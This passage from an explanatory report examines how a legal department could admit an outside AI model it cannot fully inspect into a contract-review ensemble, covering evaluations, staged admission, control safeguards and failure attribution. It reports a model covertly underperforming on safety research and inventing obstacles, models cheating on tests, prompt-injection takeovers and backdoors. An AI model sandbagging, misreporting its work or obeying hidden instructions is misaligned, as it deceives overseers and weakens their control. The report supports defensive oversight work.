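Some evaluators have more staff, computing power and access than any customer. In 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It found that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost and security, and that they showed censorship. It later judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

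In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. CAISI (2026) calls these results preliminary and says that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

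Such evaluations help someone choosing a model, but they cover different risks from the ones the legal department faces. The Kimi K3 results show what the model can do when asked to attack a network. They don't test whether it would misread a clause when it encounters a hidden cue. The American government also has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. This may affect which models and risks get attention, but it is no reason to dismiss the measurements.

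In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. A rival has good reason to look for faults that the developer missed. But the tests relied on the models' outputs, so they couldn't rule out a well-hidden backdoor.

Black-box tests can reveal large differences between models. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* reports that the security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheated to get a higher score and found rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In light of peralice's experiment, the low rate for Fable 5.2 calls for some caution, since the model may have recognised the tests. The high rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash is harder to discount.

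Gray Swan also measured how often attackers could take over a model with instructions hidden in its input. The attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro. This second test is more relevant to a contract panel than the first, because a supplier writes the text the models read.

Outsiders gained deeper access only recently, and under strict conditions. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides on requests for further access and can have non-public information removed from Transluce's report. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme but argues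 that it falls short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### What developers disclose

Customers who can't inspect a model have to rely on what its developer publishes. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, and the average fell from 58 points in the previous edition to 40 in December 2025. Part of that drop may come from stricter versions of several indicators and the addition of newly scored companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, rather than from greater secrecy.

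Seven of the companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek. Some of the models in the index, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, have since been replaced. The index can show which developers tend to be open, but the department would have to check what its vendor discloses about the current model.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect for new general-purpose models in August 2025, requires developers to give documentation to companies that build those models into their own systems. The documentation must describe the model's abilities and limitations, its architecture and size, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers can still protect trade secrets, and those that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty unless the model is powerful enough to pose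 what the Act calls systemic risk.

This documentation could help the department judge whether the fourth model is suited to contracts, and perhaps whether its training data resembles that of the current members. It would be of little use against poisoning, because a general description of web data would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among billions, and the developer might not know about them either.

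### Why full access does not settle the question

OpenAI can inspect everything about its own models, but GPT-6 Astra still surprised it. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the company's report that the model did worse work when a task was about AI safety, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly, and OpenAI's monitoring software did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly.

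OpenAI measured the effect by giving the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when the stated purpose was safety research and 16% when it was improving AI capabilities. This comparison needs only the model's outputs, so a customer with black-box access could run a similar test. If the legal department suspected that the fourth model favoured a certain supplier, it could submit the same clauses under different company names and count how often the answers changed. This can test a specific suspicion, but it wouldn't find a trigger nobody had thought of.

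Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour, has a related difficulty. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with a backdoor that made them switch from English to French or German. Some of the internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly did not control the switch, though turning off others suppressed it. A feature that detects a trigger therefore may not cause the behaviour, and finding the cause can be difficult even when researchers know the trigger and the model has at most 8 billion parameters.

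The evaluations of Chinese models also suggest that publishing a model's weights doesn't automatically lead to deeper knowledge of the model. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, but the main published findings about them still come from giving them tasks and scoring the results.

An open-weight fourth model would still let the legal department run the model itself, keep the same version for years and scan it for simple backdoors. But the panel might be less accurate. In the earlier example, the closed model decides the clauses that split the current panel and brings the panel's accuracy to 94.4%. An open-weight model that was right on only 85% of those clauses would bring it to 92%, which means 24 more errors in every 1,000 clauses. If the department thinks a backdoor very unlikely, the chance to scan for one is probably not worth those extra errors. The choice would be harder if a single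 approval triggered by a backdoor could expose the company to a loss far greater than all those errors combined.

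## How can an ensemble use a model it does not fully trust?

The legal department can start using the closed fourth model before settling every doubt about it. The model's first job can be one in which a bad answer does little damage, and the department can expand that job as evidence builds up. US bank regulators have long recommended a similar approach for models that banks buy from vendors.

### How banks handle models they cannot inspect

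A bank may buy a loan-default model from a vendor that keeps the code secret. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), says that the bank must still validate its own use of the model. For banks that can't see the code, it suggests two kinds of test. In sensitivity analysis, the bank changes an input slightly and checks that the output moves by a reasonable amount. In benchmarking, it compares the output with other models or data. The OCC warned that a difference doesn't prove the model wrong and that a close match can give false comfort. Agreement within an ensemble can also give false comfort if its members share errors.

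If the tests revealed serious problems, the bank was to reject the model or use it only within very tight limits until someone fixed them. The bank also needed to set error thresholds in advance and plan for the possible loss of the vendor.

Three agencies replaced this guidance in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should still validate vendors' models, and should consider limits or closer monitoring if they must use one before validation is complete. They should also assess risks that several models share, such as those from common data or assumptions. But the new guidance is not enforceable, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover language models like those on the contract panel.

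In November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework that helps its examiners assess generative and agentic AI systems but creates no new requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a bank generally remains accountable even when its vendor's product runs on a model from a third company with which the bank has no contract. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a model once may not be enough, because updates and new prompts can change its behaviour.

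A Reuters story in Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), reports that US regulators had asked banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can track and audit agents' decisions.

These documents record supervisors' judgment and don't measure how well the methods work on language models. Still, most of the methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the legal department can use them too.

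### Admitting the fourth model in stages

The department can begin with a silent run, in which the fourth model reads every clause the panel reads but its answers affect nothing. In 2011 the OCC recommended a similar parallel test for banks that adjusted a model, advising them to compare the old and new versions with actual outcomes and to reconsider if the new one did no better. A silent run does not protect the department's data, because the host still receives every clause.

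During the run, software can recount each decision with and without the newcomer. The most useful figure is how often the newcomer is right on clauses that split the other three models. In the earlier example, the newcomer is right on 90% of those clauses and their majority is right on 80%. If errors are independent, the newcomer would correct the majority on 18% of split clauses (0.9 × 0.2) and overturn a right answer on 8% (0.1 × 0.8).

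With 100 checked split clauses, the margin of error is about 10 points, as large as the lead the lawyers are trying to show. With 200, it is about 7. A random sample of 50 clauses a month contains about 24 splits, so collecting 200 would take more than eight months. The lawyers could speed this up by checking extra split clauses, as long as they also keep sampling unanimous ones.

On this panel, a newcomer with less than one vote can never change the result, because the three existing members have one vote each and always divide 3–0 or 2–1. A newcomer with between one and three votes decides every split, or 48% of clauses. Small weights can matter on larger panels or where members' weights already differ. Here the department should instead limit how many clauses the newcomer decides, for example by letting it decide a random tenth of the splits.

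| What the newcomer decides | Panel accuracy if it is right on 90% of splits | Panel accuracy if it is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| A random tenth of splits | 90.1% | 85.8% |
| A random half of splits | 92.0% | 70.4% |
| All splits | 94.4% | 51.2% |

The limit reduces both the possible gain and the possible loss while the department is still learning, but the possible loss is still eight times the possible gain in every row. The random choice also makes a targeted attack harder. If the newcomer is trying to get one particular clause approved, it has only a one-in-ten chance of deciding that clause, even if the other three split on it. Restricting the newcomer to low-value contracts would offer less protection against a hostile model, which could behave well until it received a valuable contract.

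The department should decide beforehand what evidence each increase requires. Otherwise, it could keep checking until a lucky month made the newcomer look good. A new use also needs new evidence. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) quotes the OCC's advice that a system approved for internal research may need further review before it affects decisions. If the panel starts reviewing leases, the newcomer should likewise return to a silent run for them.

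The department also needs a rule for suspending the newcomer. Suppose it suspends the newcomer after any month in which it gets ten or more of the 50 random clauses wrong. A newcomer that is right 90% of the time would be suspended by chance in about 2.5% of months. If its accuracy fell to 70%, the rule would catch the drop in the first month 96% of the time, compared with 56% if it fell only to 80%. A reputation score built up over a long good record could react more slowly.

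Some events should lead to suspension the first time they happen, such as an unannounced version change or an answer that contains instructions to other members. A suspended newcomer can go back to a silent run, where the department can still measure its performance.

### What each role lets through

The newcomer could send a clause to a lawyer whenever it disagreed with the majority of the other three, instead of deciding splits. Its own answer would never become the panel's answer. The table assumes that errors are independent, that the newcomer is normally right on 90% of every kind of clause, and that lawyers are always right.

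| Newcomer's role | Uncaught errors | Clauses sent to a lawyer | Uncaught errors if it is always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4% | 0% | 10.4% |
| Decides every split | 5.6% | 0% | 48.8% |
| Dissents | 1.0% | 18.3% | 10.4% |

A hostile outside model that can only dissent can't cause more uncaught errors than the three original models make on their own. At worst, it would leave their errors unflagged and flag their correct answers. A newcomer that was always wrong would send 89.6% of clauses to the lawyers, but that would be easy to notice.

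Reviewing dissents takes up the lawyers' time. Even with an honest newcomer, about half of the dissents would be false alarms, and lawyers who see too many false alarms may stop reading carefully. Greenberg Traurig similarly says of the OCC's framework that reviewers need enough information, time and authority to reject an answer, and that a high volume of approvals can undermine their oversight. Lawyers also can't rely on dissent to catch a mistake that every member makes.

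The newcomer could also propose an answer for the other members to check. On a yes-or-no question about a clause, this is the same as dissent, because rejecting a "yes" means answering "no". The roles differ on open-ended work, such as rewriting a clause, where the newcomer may suggest wording that no other member would have found. The danger is that the other members may accept a plausible mistake.

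Let *p* be the share of the newcomer's proposals that are right, and *b* the share of wrong proposals that pass the check. The share of proposals that are wrong and still get through is

(1 − *p*) × *b*

This can never exceed *b*, however bad the newcomer is.

| | Newcomer right 70% of the time | Newcomer always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check passes 20% of wrong proposals | 6% | 20% |
| Check passes 1% of wrong proposals | 0.3% | 1% |

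If the ensemble can check a proposal well, it hardly matters which model made it. Software can redo arithmetic, and a proof-checking program can verify every step of a formal proof, so *b* is close to zero for both. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Code is harder to check because tests cover only some inputs, and a program with a backdoor could pass them all.

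Repeated attempts weaken any imperfect check. If each wrong proposal has an independent 1% chance of passing and the outside model submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The ensemble's owner should therefore limit retries.

The legal department can make part of its task checkable by asking the outside model to quote the sentence that creates unlimited liability, then having software confirm that the sentence appears in the contract. If a contract caps liability at twelve months' fees, software could also recalculate the cap. These checks would catch invented quotations and arithmetic errors, but not a misreading of a real sentence.

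### Safeguards and their costs

The other models should treat the outside model's text as data, never as instructions. The department can ensure this by passing on only its "yes" or "no" to them, and the lawyers could still read its reasoning.

The outside model should also have as few permissions as possible. Greenberg Traurig lists minimal permissions, rate limits and kill switches among the controls in the OCC's framework. The contract model needs no tools to answer yes or no. The department could remove suppliers' names and prices before sending a clause to the host, but a clause may depend on a price or definition elsewhere in the contract, so removing information can cause errors. The silent run should use the same redactions as the real work, or its results won't apply.

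It helps to write these limits so that someone can test them. Mayer Brown notes that the OCC may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the outside model's job is to answer yes or no and it instead advises the company to sign, the department should record a failure even if the advice is good.

Staying on one version of the model keeps old test results relevant, although only a substitution audit can test whether the host still serves that version. The department also misses any improvements in later versions, and the host may eventually withdraw the old one. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* suggests contract terms that cover material changes and incident reporting. The length of notice also matters, because if a silent run takes eight months and the host gives 60 days' notice, the department must either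 work without the outside model for a while or accept the new version on less evidence.

Repeating the same test questions every month makes changes easier to spot, because a different score can't come from easier or harder questions. But a host could learn to recognise the questions, or they could end up in the model's training data. Adding fresh questions each month reduces this risk but takes more of the lawyers' time.

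### Tracing a failure to a member

When the models in an ensemble vote separately, a record of every vote is enough to show which ones were wrong. Software can also recount without the outside model's vote to show whether it changed the result. Once the models read one another's work, finding the cause of an error becomes much harder.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the standard test of how well a method can identify the agent responsible for a failure. It is a collection of records from failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

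Newer results are better. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) worked backwards from the visible failure through the steps whose information led to it. They selected up to four possible causes, and a model then judged whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked various models to find the cause.

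| Method and records | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, longer runs | 12% | 4% |
| Tracing errors backwards with GPT-4o, longer runs | 74% | 33% |
| Asking Claude Opus 5, longer runs | 82% | 36% |
| Random choice, shorter runs | 29% | 19% |
| Tracing errors backwards with GPT-4o, shorter runs | 67% | 50% |
| Asking Claude Opus 5, shorter runs | 67% | 51% |

The Opus percentages are rough because they are based on only 28 longer runs and 63 shorter ones. They also cover fewer runs than the results for tracing errors backwards, so small differences between the two methods are meaningless. It is clearer that even good methods miss the exact step at least about half the time.

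Complete records make it easier to find which agent caused a failure, and at which step. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions and everything it had read. An AI investigator with these records identified the responsible agent 65.9% of the time and the responsible step 30.3% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, the figures fell to about 54% and 17%. The investigator was also given the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, it scored 59.1% and 26.1% from complete records.

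How the records are organised also matters. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that turning each record into a map of which steps influenced which, and improving how the model reads it, raised step accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2% with the same underlying model.

Ordinary monitoring data may omit the information needed to find where an error began. Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, built artificial workflows in which an agent selects the wrong record early on and a later tool correctly carries out the mistaken choice. From standard monitoring data, five models could nearly always tell that a run had failed, but they found where the error began at most 0.5% of the time. With complete data, they found it between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the content of the agents' decisions reduced the success rate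 to zero for every model. This is partly a result of the design, because the records of two different faults are identical without that content, but it is still a good reason to log what each member chose and which document it relied on, not just whether the step finished.

Some failures cannot be attributed to a single agent. When a checker misses a mistake it was supposed to catch, Chen and colleagues blame the checker rather than the agent that made the mistake. Under that rule, a false statement by the outside model could count against the current member responsible for checking it, so the department should record both errors. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and accepts that experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure.

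A larger test, Who&When Pro, avoids much of this ambiguity. According to *ReCast* (2026), it was built by inserting one error into each of thousands of successful runs and keeping the 12,326 that then failed. The cause of each failure is therefore known, but real failures may involve several errors at once. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the test's single-agent runs because existing methods already solve nearly all of them, so the remaining difficulty is mainly in runs with several agents.

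Automated blame alone is too unreliable to justify removing a newcomer. Suppose the newcomer causes 10% of a four-member group's failures, and an automated investigator names the right member 66% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The investigator blames the newcomer correctly in 6.6% of failures (0.1 × 0.66) and wrongly in 10.2% (0.9 × 0.34 / 3), so about 61% of the accusations against the newcomer would be false. The lawyers can use an investigator's report to decide where to look, but a person should confirm the cause before the department acts.

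### What an identity scheme can establish

Tracing a failure to a member helps little if nobody knows who runs that member. Several schemes aim to give agents a lasting identity. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different providers work together, each agent has an "agent card", a file that lists its provider, address and skills. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, defines public registries of agents. Zhang and colleagues report that one of these registries gives users a standard way to post and look up feedback, and they name several projects that compute reputation scores for agents.

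The US standards agency NIST is at an earlier stage. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). NIST took public comments on a related project, about agents' identity and permissions, until 2 April. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the project may lead to a demonstration of how companies can apply existing login and access standards to agents.

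If the department can verify who issued the fourth model's card, the card can show which company is responsible for the model. It doesn't establish that the model reads indemnity clauses well, because the provider writes its list of skills, and it doesn't prove which weights produced an answer. Public feedback is some evidence of quality, but it may come from users with different tasks or from the provider's own accounts.

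A lasting identity makes a bad record harder to escape. Without one, a provider whose model the department had removed could offer it again under a new name. This remains possible even with a registry if new identities are easy to get. Starting every new identity with a silent run makes this less rewarding, because the provider would have to give good answers for months before the model could influence any clause.
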